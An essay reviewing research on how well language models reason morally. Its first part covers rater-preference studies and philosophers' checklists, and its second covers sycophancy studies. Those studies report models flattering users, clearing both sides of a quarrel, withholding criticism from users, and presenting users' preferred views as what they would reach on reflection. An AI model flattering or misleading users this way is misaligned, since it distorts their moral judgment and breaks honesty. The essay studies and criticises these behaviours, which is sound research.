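A computer passes Alan Turing's test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version but noticed that a machine could fail it by giving recognisably better answers than a person. In their comparative Moral Turing Test, judges instead say which answers are morally better, and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the person's.

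Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran such a comparison with 299 American adults and analyzed the responses of 286. Participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the passages. They compared each pair on ten qualities, including which passage they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous.

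Participants received a score for each quality, from −10 for always choosing GPT-4 to +10 for always choosing the student. The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement and −1.17 for virtue. Someone who chose GPT-4 six times and the student four times would score −2, so the preference was consistent but not overwhelming. There was no reliable difference in how compassionate, emotional or biased GPT-4 and the students seemed.

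The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71 percent of the time. Most said that word choice and length had helped them.

The answers about the robbery show how easy the moral question was. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working person, although the case doesn't mention the victim's work. GPT-4's answer, which cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy", is tidier, but both condemn the robbery, and neither would teach most adults anything about ethics. On questions this easy, ratings mostly measure how well each answer explains a judgment the reader already shares.

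### GPT-4 and GPT-4o against a professional

The *New York Times* column The Ethicist provides harder questions and a stronger human adviser to compare with AI. Its author, Kwame Anthony Appiah, is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters considered GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

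GPT-4o may have had an unfair advantage because some of the columns dated from the period its training data covered, so it could have learned from Appiah's published replies. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style.

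The first set of ratings, collected in 2023, came from 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, and the ratings for Appiah and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. Others saw both replies and picked GPT-4's as the more useful one in 57 percent of cases. The public picked it 59.6 percent of the time, the business students 51.3 percent and the experts 55.5 percent.

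Only 11 experts made these direct choices. The uncertainty range for their preference runs from about 34 to 75 percent, so the result is consistent with a preference for either author. Their ratings are still evidence against the idea that informed readers would find GPT-4's advice plainly worse. But raters judged how useful the advice was, and readers can find advice useful because it is kind, practical or easy to follow, even if its moral reasoning is weak.

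Meincke and colleagues then randomly assigned 642 new participants to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI system such as ChatGPT. They chose the human in 72.6 percent of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice, were told which was the human's, and preferred it 53.2 percent of the time. The third group read the same advice without being told who wrote it, and preferred the human's 46.3 percent of the time.

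Reading the advice apparently made people much less reluctant to take it from an AI system. However, the first group said whom they would want to consult, while the second said which of two texts was more useful, so the different questions may explain some of the drop. The second and third groups are easier to compare because they read the same texts. Naming the authors raised the preference for the human by about seven points.

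### What a blind rating measures

Even when the author's name is hidden, a rater can respond to a chatbot's style without suspecting that a chatbot wrote the text. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) reports systematic differences between human and model prose in grammar and rhetoric. The differences are larger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as chatbots.

In the selection model above, a judge's score was the sum of a text's soundness and everything else that makes it persuasive. A blind comparison shows only which text has the higher total. GPT-4 could win 57 percent of comparisons because its reasoning was better, or because its reasoning was slightly worse but its paragraphs were clearer and its tone was warmer. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate of 57 percent more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation was right.

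*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the high ratings to style. Aharoni's team had already named style as a possible influence. The researchers capped the length of GPT-4's passages, but these still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages. They chose not to match the lengths exactly because they wanted answers typical of the model. They also observed that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use the choice of words to work out what a text means. A well-organised answer may help someone see the reasons for a judgment, but the same organisation can also make a bad argument more convincing.

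The results from The Ethicist are somewhat harder to explain by style, because GPT-4 had a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and did as well as he did. But one sample probably didn't remove every difference in style, and imitating a professional philosopher could also make the advice seem more authoritative than its reasoning justified.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 230 people answers from humans and from two GPT-3.5 models to dilemmas like the trolley cases. Participants guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification. They agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. But in dilemmas like Push, where the person must harm someone directly, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones.

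The researchers interpret the first result as a bias against AI, but they did not assign people's beliefs about who wrote each answer, and someone who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it. The seven-point effect of naming the authors in Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because the names were shown at random. Labels can therefore make ratings too low, just as polish can make them too high, because neither has anything to do with whether the argument is sound.

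The preference for AI answers in Push-like dilemmas may not reflect better reasoning either. It was statistically reliable for only one of the two models, and that model was less likely than people to approve of causing the harm. Words such as "save" and "deaths", which suggest weighing lives against each other, predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. The agreement score counted the verdict as well as the justification, so the model may have scored well partly because readers preferred its verdict.

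Garcia and colleagues also tried to test the effect of style by having GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typing errors. Readers then showed no preference for the AI answers in the Push-like dilemmas. This is weak evidence for the style explanation, because that model's original answers had no reliable advantage either. Length and typing errors affected people's guesses about who had written an answer, but did not predict whether they agreed with it. Simple surface features may therefore explain less of the ratings than critics suspect, at least in this study. Other aspects of style, such as how confident or balanced an answer sounds, are harder to measure.

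### Asking raters about the parts of moral reasoning

The evidence that models have real ability is stronger when researchers test skills separately. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of ordinary people to do five things with each moral case: pick out the relevant features, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a conclusion, and identify missing information. Other members of the public then compared pairs of answers on each skill.

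The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. For each one, the researchers chose the best of four to six human answers to compare with the models' answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any skill, and several did better. GPT-4o had the largest lead, 0.33 points for picking out relevant features. The scale works like the reward-model scores described earlier, so this lead means GPT-4o would beat the human answer about 58 percent of the time.

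Published cases may have appeared in the models' training data. They also usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that point to what matters. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases with fewer moral cues and more distracting detail. Three models did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the human answers on this skill in the first experiment, did worst. Its new score implied that it would win only about 41 percent of comparisons.

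This reversal is some evidence against the idea that ratings measure only polish. Claude presumably wrote as fluently about the new cases as about the old ones, yet raters liked its answers less. The reversal doesn't prove that the distracting details caused the drop, because the two experiments used different cases and different human answers, and most raters in the second lived in Britain instead of North America. Giving the same models the same cases with and without the distracting details would have shown whether they did.

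The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and raters did not find them significantly better than ordinary people's answers on any skill. Philosophical training may add little when the problem is an everyday dispute between friends or relatives, or it may add something that the raters, who had no such training, couldn't see. The ratings don't show which is true, so it is hard to say what it would mean for a model to be rated above the philosophers.

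The raters also did not agree closely with one another. On average, 72 to 73 percent of them sided with the majority in each comparison. That is better than chance, but with an average of nine to twelve raters per comparison, random choices would already produce majorities of about 61 to 64 percent.

### Scoring answers against philosophers' checklists

Another approach replaces the reader's overall impression with a checklist. For *MoReBench* (2026), Chiu and colleagues assembled 1,000 moral scenarios with 23,018 criteria written by experts, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. In one scenario, a student who wants to bring a German shepherd to college considers buying an online letter certifying it as an emotional-support animal. One criterion is that the answer honestly considers whether a small dormitory room is a humane place for such a dog. Each criterion has a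 weight from −3 to 3, with negative weights for faults. Chiu and colleagues use a language model to check which criteria an answer meets.

An answer that never mentions the dog's welfare gets no credit on a checklist for sounding wise. Checklists can still favour long answers, which have room for more considerations, so the benchmark has a second version that penalises length. The grading model also makes mistakes. *Notes on MoReBench* puts the grader's F1 score at about 76 percent, a measure that accounts for both the criteria it wrongly passes and those it wrongly fails.

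Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 percent, but this doesn't necessarily contradict their success with raters, because philosophers never took the same test. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that without human scores nobody can tell whether 60 percent is worse than human, equal to it or better. They also argue that a good answer needn't mention every relevant consideration, since its purpose is to give useful advice, whereas a philosopher writing a checklist tries to think of everything.

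So the models were given the philosophers' task and wrote their own checklists for 100 of the scenarios. The original benchmark's grading model then judged whether each human criterion had an equivalent in those checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 percent of the human criteria by weight, GPT-5.4 covered 88.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 percent.

These figures are good evidence that models can name the considerations philosophers name, but weaker evidence of judgment. The measure doesn't penalize trivial or mistaken criteria, so a longer list is more likely to cover the philosophers' list. In a separate sample of 100 cases, GPT-5.4's lists averaged about 36 criteria and the philosophers' about 23. Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent of the philosophers' criteria, although their ordinary answers scored below 60 percent on the benchmark. If a very small model can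 nearly match a leading one, the test probably measures knowledge of what people commonly say about such cases. Zhu and Lazar also had no figure for how much of one philosopher's checklist another philosopher would cover.

The result also depends on the grader. Over all 500 public scenarios, an automatic comparison of wording found close matches for only 53.5 percent of the points in the human lists. Such comparisons miss matching points that are worded differently, as Zhu and Lazar acknowledge. But the grading model may have accepted too many matches, because it was told to accept a match even if one list phrased the point as a failure or a bad outcome. Having people check a sample of the matches would show which error was larger.

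Models also raised points the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar examined the 100 scenarios that seemed richest in points found only in the human lists. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only the model's list contained and 2,542 that only the human list contained. The largest categories were uneven:

| Kind of point | Only in human lists | Only in model lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
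| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of knowledge | 285 | 829 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations that come with a role | 176 | 173 |

Most of the models' lead is in practical wisdom and framing, which includes presenting the dilemma in a balanced way, connecting reasons to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. These qualities improve an answer, but they are close to the presentation that critics suspect of inflating the ratings. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these points may not count as moral considerations. The models' lead on duties and rights is more interesting. In a case about a music journalist, GPT-5.4 noted that the journalist's lifelong love of the band was a possible conflict of interest, a point the philosopher's list left out.

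Lastly, Zhu and Lazar argue that the philosophers' criteria were often too narrow. The benchmark's own instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 flagged 44 percent of the human criteria as breaking this rule and generated new wording for them, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. With the new criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

Some criteria deserved rewriting. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with "an unclear path forward", which a good answer could omit. The new version requires an answer to address the practical implications of refusing. But looser criteria are easier to meet, and models did both the rewriting and the final grading. When three models judged which criteria followed the rule, all three ranked the human-written ones last. The models came from different companies,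 so one model favoring its own work doesn't fully explain the result, but models may generally favor model-written text.

Such a benchmark has a deeper limit as a test of insight. Criteria that most good answers would meet can show whether an answer is competent, but an answer earns no credit under them for raising a consideration that almost everyone has overlooked, even though an advance in ethics might begin with one. The criteria also can't settle how to weigh the considerations. Two answers about wills could both mention parents' special duties and the strangers' lives, meet the same criteria and reach opposite conclusions. Zhu and Lazar grant that checklists of this kind can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

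### What would count as evidence of better insight

A better study could use arguments whose faults the researchers already know. They could write one version of the argument about wills with accurate figures and another that relies on a charity's inflated ones. They could then write each version in both polished chatbot prose and plain prose of the same length, and give raters access to the real figures. Comparing the ratings would show how much soundness and polish each contribute.

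Until someone measures how much soundness and polish each affect raters' choices, a model's 57 percent win rate against human writers can't show whose reasoning is better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters chose a sound argument over a flawed one 70 percent of the time when both were equally polished, but only 45 percent of the time when the flawed one was polished and the sound one plain. On the log-odds scale used for reward models, soundness would be worth 0.85 points and polish 1.05, so a polished argument would beat an equally sound plain one 74 percent of the time. If a polished model won only 57 percent of its comparisons with a plain human writer, its arguments would probably be less sound than the human's.

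To support a claim that a model surpasses human ethics, researchers should compare it with people who know the subject and have time, reference works and a chance to revise. Undergraduates writing a few sentences for a survey don't show the best that people can do, and a newspaper columnist has to keep readers interested within a limited space. The cases should be new, and each should come in a tidy and an untidy form. Researchers should also put the same question to a model in several ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could depend on details as small as whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Aharoni and colleagues kept only GPT-4's first answer to each question, so their study could not detect such instability.

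Planted errors can show whether raters notice known flaws, but moral insight has to improve on earlier judgments. To look for such insight, researchers could take the points from Zhu and Lazar's lists that only models or only philosophers raised, rewrite them all in the same plain style, and ask other philosophers which ones should affect the verdict. If the models' points changed more minds, and the changes survived a few weeks and the best available objections, that would be much better evidence of insight than a preference between two pieces of advice. It still wouldn't show whether the model held its view because of those points, which is the difference between moral competence and mere performance. And if all the philosophers shared a mistaken assumption, they might reject the models' best point.

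## Predicting what someone would value on reflection, and telling them what they want to hear

A panel of raters can share a mistaken assumption, so their current approval may be the wrong target for an AI system. A natural alternative is to aim for people's idealized values, which are the values they would endorse if they knew more, had more time and thought more clearly.

Philosophers call one way of working towards idealized values "reflective equilibrium". As Carlsmith describes it, people revise their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Someone might think it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to eat dogs, and also that an animal's capacity to suffer determines how people may treat it. If pigs can suffer as much as dogs, she has to give up one of these views, and another person in her position might give up a different one. Idealized values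 belong to a particular person, unlike the verdicts of Hare's archangel, which would be the same whoever consulted him.

### The present self grades the prediction

Nobody can check a prediction of idealized values against the reflection it describes, because that reflection hasn't happened. The only person available to judge it is the user as they are now. If one chatbot tells a meat eater that she would give up meat after long reflection, and another tells her that she would keep eating it but choose better farms, she will probably prefer the second answer, and training on human feedback would then reward it.

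People find their present opinions plausible, so a prediction that they would keep those opinions on reflection sounds accurate as well as pleasant, even to people who aren't vain.

Sycophantic extrapolation means presenting the position a person would most like to hold as the one they would reach after careful reflection. The term is a descriptive label, not an established diagnosis, and it applies whether or not the system intends to flatter. Such an answer may be harder to dismiss than an ordinary compliment, because the user must disagree with a supposedly wiser version of themselves.

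Flattery of this sort could mislead even a perfectly rational listener, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show with a short piece of probability theory. A person tells a chatbot their hypothesis, h\*. An unbiased chatbot would reply with evidence drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with evidence of the kind one would expect to see if h\* were true. The listener doesn't know this and updates in the normal way, by Bayes' rule:

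p(h | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | h) × p(h)

Every reply fits h\*, so the listener grows more confident in it. But the chatbot took h\* from the listener, so its replies contain no new information about whether h\* is true.

Suppose 100 people are each 60 percent confident that eating animals is permissible. Sixty of them tell a chatbot that it is permissible, and the other 40 try out the opposite view by telling the chatbot that it is wrong. Each person then hears five arguments for the side they named, and treats each argument as twice as likely to come up if that side is right as if it is wrong. The 60 end up 98 percent confident that eating animals is permissible, and the 40 end up about 96 percent confident that it is wrong. The group's average confidence that it is permissible is still about 60 percent.

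Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. When the chatbot showed them random sequences of even numbers, regardless of their guesses, 29.5 percent found the rule. When they used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to show, only 5.9 percent did, and participants' confidence in that group rose about as much as it did under openly sycophantic instructions. The puzzle has an answer that can expose the mistake, but a user who asks what they would value on reflection has no such answer to check against.

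### Two users ask about eating animals

Ana eats meat and thinks this is acceptable if the animals have lived well. Ben thinks killing animals for food is wrong. Each asks a chatbot what they would believe after ten years of careful thought with all the relevant facts.

The chatbot tells Ana that she would arrive at an ethic of stewardship, rejecting factory farms and eating less meat but concluding that killing an animal painlessly after a good life does not wrong it. It tells Ben that he would move beyond sympathy to the principle that no creature with interests of its own is a resource, and that he would extend this principle to leather and zoos. Each user hears a refined version of what they already believed, but the answers look more like forecasts than compliments because they use serious philosophical ideas and ask for a small sacrifice.

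This could be flattery, but it could also be correct. On some metaethical views (theories of what moral claims are and what makes them true), the right answer depends partly on a person's starting values. Subjectivists, for instance, think whether a moral claim is true depends on the attitudes of the person making it. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to questions such as medical experiments on pigs, and that people may still care about extending it in their own way. If so, Ana and Ben could both reflect perfectly and still disagree. Moral realists, who think moral questions have answers independent of anyone's attitudes, would say at least one of them must be mistaken.

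But the chatbot predicted what Ana would come to think, and that prediction can be accurate even if moral realism is true and Ana would still be wrong after ten years. Metaethics affects how much moral weight her future opinion has. Whether the chatbot was flattering her depends on what its prediction responded to, which experiments can test. The simplest is a reversed-stance test, which repeats a question with the user's stated side reversed and everything else unchanged.

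| What the experimenter changes | A flattering system | A system that follows starting values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses Ana's stated opinion but keeps a detailed account of her other values | Reverses its forecast | Changes its forecast little |
| Keeps her opinion but changes a deeper value, such as how much animal suffering matters to her | Keeps its forecast | Often changes its forecast |
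| Presents Ana as a stranger instead of as the user | Predicts a change of mind more often | Gives the same forecast |

The account of Ana's values has to be detailed, because her opinion about meat is evidence of what she cares about. If a forecaster had little other evidence, even an honest one would give Ana and Ben different answers.

Researchers could also compare a chatbot's forecasts with the views people hold after they reflect. Suppose 1,000 meat eaters spend a year reading the best arguments for and against eating meat, and 100 of them change their minds. A chatbot that told all 1,000 they would keep their present view would be right 90 percent of the time. High overall accuracy therefore wouldn't rule out flattery, and researchers would need to look at the forecasts for the 100 who changed. A year of reading is far less than ideal reflection, but if a chatbot can't predict how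 that year changes people's views, there is no obvious reason to trust its predictions about deeper reflection.

### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

Most research on moral flattery concerns a simpler situation, in which a user describes a quarrel and asks who was wrong. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reversed-stance test built from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had found the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. The model being tested then judged each version separately, answering only with the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault". Its moral sycophancy score is the percentage of pairs in which it found both narrators not at fault.

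In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother. A model that sides with each narrator in turn isn't applying one standard about who was to blame. Testing only one version wouldn't reveal this, because a model that disagrees with Reddit about a single post may simply have different moral standards.

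The 11 models cleared both sides in 48 percent of pairs on average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15 percent, GPT-5 in 22 percent, GPT-4o in 40 percent and Llama-3 8B in 68 percent.

A model can clear both sides without trying to please either narrator. One that flipped a coin would do so in 25 percent of pairs, and one that ignored the story and cleared 70 percent of narrators at random would do so in 49 percent. A model might also judge that neither party did anything wrong, but the two permitted answers don't include that verdict. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o's score fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and Llama-3.3 70B's stayed at about 67 percent. These models may have been accepting whichever account they read more than trying to please its author.

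The rewritten posts also have faults. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Alexis Wang found that 52 percent of them had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. However, the test does respond to sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a score of 40.7 percent under instructions to be mildly sycophantic and 62.7 percent when the instructions called for strong sycophancy.

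More recent models still clear both sides, but how often depends on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 of the pairs to four models through both the developer connections that researchers normally use and the public chat websites. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 points higher on the website, while DeepSeek's was lower there, at 43 percent compared with 82.3 percent through the developer connection. A score measured through the developer connection can therefore be far from the rate Ana would encounter on the chat website.

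### What models hold back from the user

Much flattery takes the form of tact or evasion, and a one-word verdict leaves no room for either. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) let seven models answer freely. They first asked each model to evaluate the narrator of a forum post as if the narrator were a third party, using five wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as a message from the user.

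In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet and pushes the jury towards a conviction. A model asked to evaluate the juror called this highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. When the user was the juror, the model said the experience must have been surprising and mildly reminded the user that jurors should be impartial.

Across 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the models withheld between 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts when replying to the user. They seldom turned favourable verdicts into critical ones (4 percent for Llama and none for Claude). Most models withheld more criticism when told about the user's mood, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

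Only the third-party prompt explicitly asked for an evaluation, so some of the difference may come from the question rather than from whom the model was addressing. Asking the same question in both versions would separate these effects. Even so, the models produced the criticism in response to the third-party prompt, so they were capable of it. Similarly, a chatbot that gives Ana a comfortable forecast may be able to give a less comfortable one about a stranger with the same values.

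Models don't yield to every opinion. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then reminded each model of its answer and showed it a persuasive argument for a different position. The models' average answers moved 30 to 50 percent of the distance towards a position one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent of the distance towards one four or more points away. This pattern didn't appear on factual questions. In further experiments, the models' answers also depended on who supposedly held the opposing view. The more capable models resisted a majority of other AI agents but gave way when the agents were unanimous.

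The models moved more readily towards views near their own than towards distant ones, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they were told. But the result doesn't show that they revised their answers for good reasons, because the dilemmas have no agreed solutions and every argument was meant to persuade. It suggests that a user whose opinion is already close to a model's can move the model closer still, and the conversation may then feel like two independent minds converging.

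### Where the tendency comes from

Researchers usually attribute sycophancy to human preferences. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models trained on their choices, often preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones, and many later papers treated human-feedback training as the cause. *ELEPHANT* gives this explanation some support. In three collections of paired answers to requests for advice, the preferred answers emotionally validated the user slightly more often than the rejected ones, 38 percent of the time compared with 33 percent.

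Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. They used three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from every stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes between pretraining and preference training. By the end of that stage, the models had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On *ELEPHANT*'s measures of validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5 percent after pretraining to 74.5 percent after fine-tuning, then fell slightly to 73.7 percent after preference training.

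These results count against the claim that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in small models. People's taste for flattery may still have contributed through the fine-tuning data, because large commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of it. In an exception that matters for ethics, preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement with users' opinions by 7.2 points, mainly on philosophical questions, where fine-tuning had had little effect.

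The user's approval is therefore one of several causes of sycophantic extrapolation. A model could also learn it by imitating the many human advisers who tell people that deep down they already know the answer. Better raters wouldn't remove the habit if developers kept training the model on examples of such advice.

### What flattery does to moral judgment

In a separate series of experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering advice affects those who receive it (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the readers. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed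 users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

Participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the conflict, after flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | 2.07 points higher (62%) | 1.34 points lower (28%) |
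| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 1.55 points higher (43%) | 1.04 points lower (21%) |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 1.03 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

In the imagined disputes, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, so the differences between the groups combine the effects of flattery and criticism. A third group that received no advice would have separated the two effects. The smaller effects in the live conversations are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

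Participants also trusted the flattering replies more. In the preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality, although these replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply did not significantly change its effect. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, which is a particular concern when a chatbot presents flattery as a prediction of what the user would value on reflection.

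People may have trouble protecting themselves from sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that users are unlikely to notice it as it happens. Warnings may not solve the problem. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed people's view of a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence.

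Cheng's experiments measured opinions right after the advice, so they don't show how long the effects last. A small study of deliberate persuasion, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), suggests that changes in moral opinions can last. In it, 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments, and the shifts were larger two weeks later than just after the conversation. But that chatbot argued with people, and the effects of flattery may fade faster.

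### Carlsmith's proposal

In January 2026, Carlsmith proposed that developers build AI systems that do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He chose "human-like" over "correct" because he thinks parts of philosophy, especially ethics, might have no answer that every rational being would accept. AI systems will have to apply concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations no human has faced, and he wants them to extend those concepts as people would on reflection.

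Carlsmith divides the task into capability, which is whether a system can do this kind of philosophy, and disposition, which is whether it actually does. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to gain the capability by default, so he considers disposition the main problem. The experiment by Li and colleagues fits this division, because the models could criticise what a narrator had done but often withheld the criticism when the narrator was the user.

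Sycophantic extrapolation is a hard case for the proposal because it looks like success. A system that flatters Ana presents its answer as exactly what Carlsmith asks for, and she will tend to agree that it is. Carlsmith also thinks people may reflect in different ways, which makes the failure harder to spot, because Ben's receiving the opposite answer doesn't show that either answer was wrong.

Carlsmith would train systems on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially examples of people extending a concept to a real situation. These would help more against flattery if they included people who had reached conclusions they disliked. He would also use the best human evaluators. A philosopher judging Ana's forecast has no stake in her dinner, which removes one source of bias, but still judges with present-day opinions. He also suggests studying how systems behave when they can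 reflect, which seems more promising here because researchers could run reversed-stance tests on the results.

In discussing manipulation, Carlsmith observes that a very capable system may know that a person's answer to a question would change with how the system framed it, so asking the person doesn't settle the matter. Reflection can depend on framing in the same way. If Ana would give up meat after reading about slaughterhouses first, but keep eating it after reading about traditional farming first, there may be no single view that she would reach on reflection. A system that predicts one of these outcomes and then chooses her reading can make its own prediction come true. An honest forecast would include both outcomes and the reading order that leads to each.

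Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems need to get all of this right. People constantly make philosophical mistakes and still get by, and he worries most about mistakes that nobody later corrects. A flattering forecast could be such a mistake, because a user who believes ten years of thought would confirm their opinion has less reason to do the thinking.

### The pull of the familiar

Replacing the user with a panel of independent raters would reduce flattery of individuals, but the system could still flatter everyone's shared assumptions. Suppose careful reflection would lead Ana to worry about the suffering of insects, or of wild animals that no human has harmed. Most raters would mark down an accurate forecast as absurd and prefer one in which she buys free-range eggs, so training would teach the system to predict moderate, familiar conclusions for everyone. A reversed-stance test wouldn't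 reveal the problem, since Ana and Ben would receive the same conventional answer.

There is little direct evidence of this error in training. Wang and Koch's models were less responsive to distant moral views than to near ones, even after controlling for argument quality. The researchers based the experiment on older social psychology research, which found that people are open to views within a certain range of their own and reject those beyond it. If raters of moral arguments do the same, they will approve of small improvements on common opinion and reject large ones, however good the reasons.

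Measures of sycophancy can contain the same error. Besides its paired posts, *ELEPHANT* uses posts whose writers Reddit readers judged to be at fault, and it counts a model as sycophantic if it validates those writers more than human commenters did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts reflect Western and especially American norms. In many American towns in the 1850s, most people would have said it was wrong to shelter someone escaping slavery, and a model that told a person they were right to do so would have looked sycophantic. The paired posts are less vulnerable to this error, because a model that has a consistent view of who was at fault will absolve only one side, even if its view is unpopular.

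Making models more critical is not enough either. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped reassuring users altogether, even where reassurance was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" mostly made the models apply the instruction to every message or to none. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, 14.1 percent of participants found the rule when they saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses, about half as many as when the sequences were random. A chatbot could likewise choose what to present without regard to the user's view, for example by gathering the strongest considerations about eating animals before it learns what the user eats.

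## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict

When a chatbot clears a user of blame for a quarrel, it usually gives reasons about the quarrel itself. Those reasons may leave out the fact that the user was one of the people quarrelling, even if that fact changed the verdict. Raters and checklists can't detect this omission because they assess only the text. To find out whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, researchers have to change the case or question the model further and see how its answers change.

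### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They adapt this from Noam Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of a language and their use of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, explains why inferring competence from performance is riskier with a language model than with a person. We usually attribute a person's good answers to moral questions to understanding, but a model may answer well because its training data contained similar questions and their answers.

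The facsimile problem is that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the moral reasoning it writes out. The review adds that if moral competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Haas and colleagues' definition requires less, which makes it possible to test.

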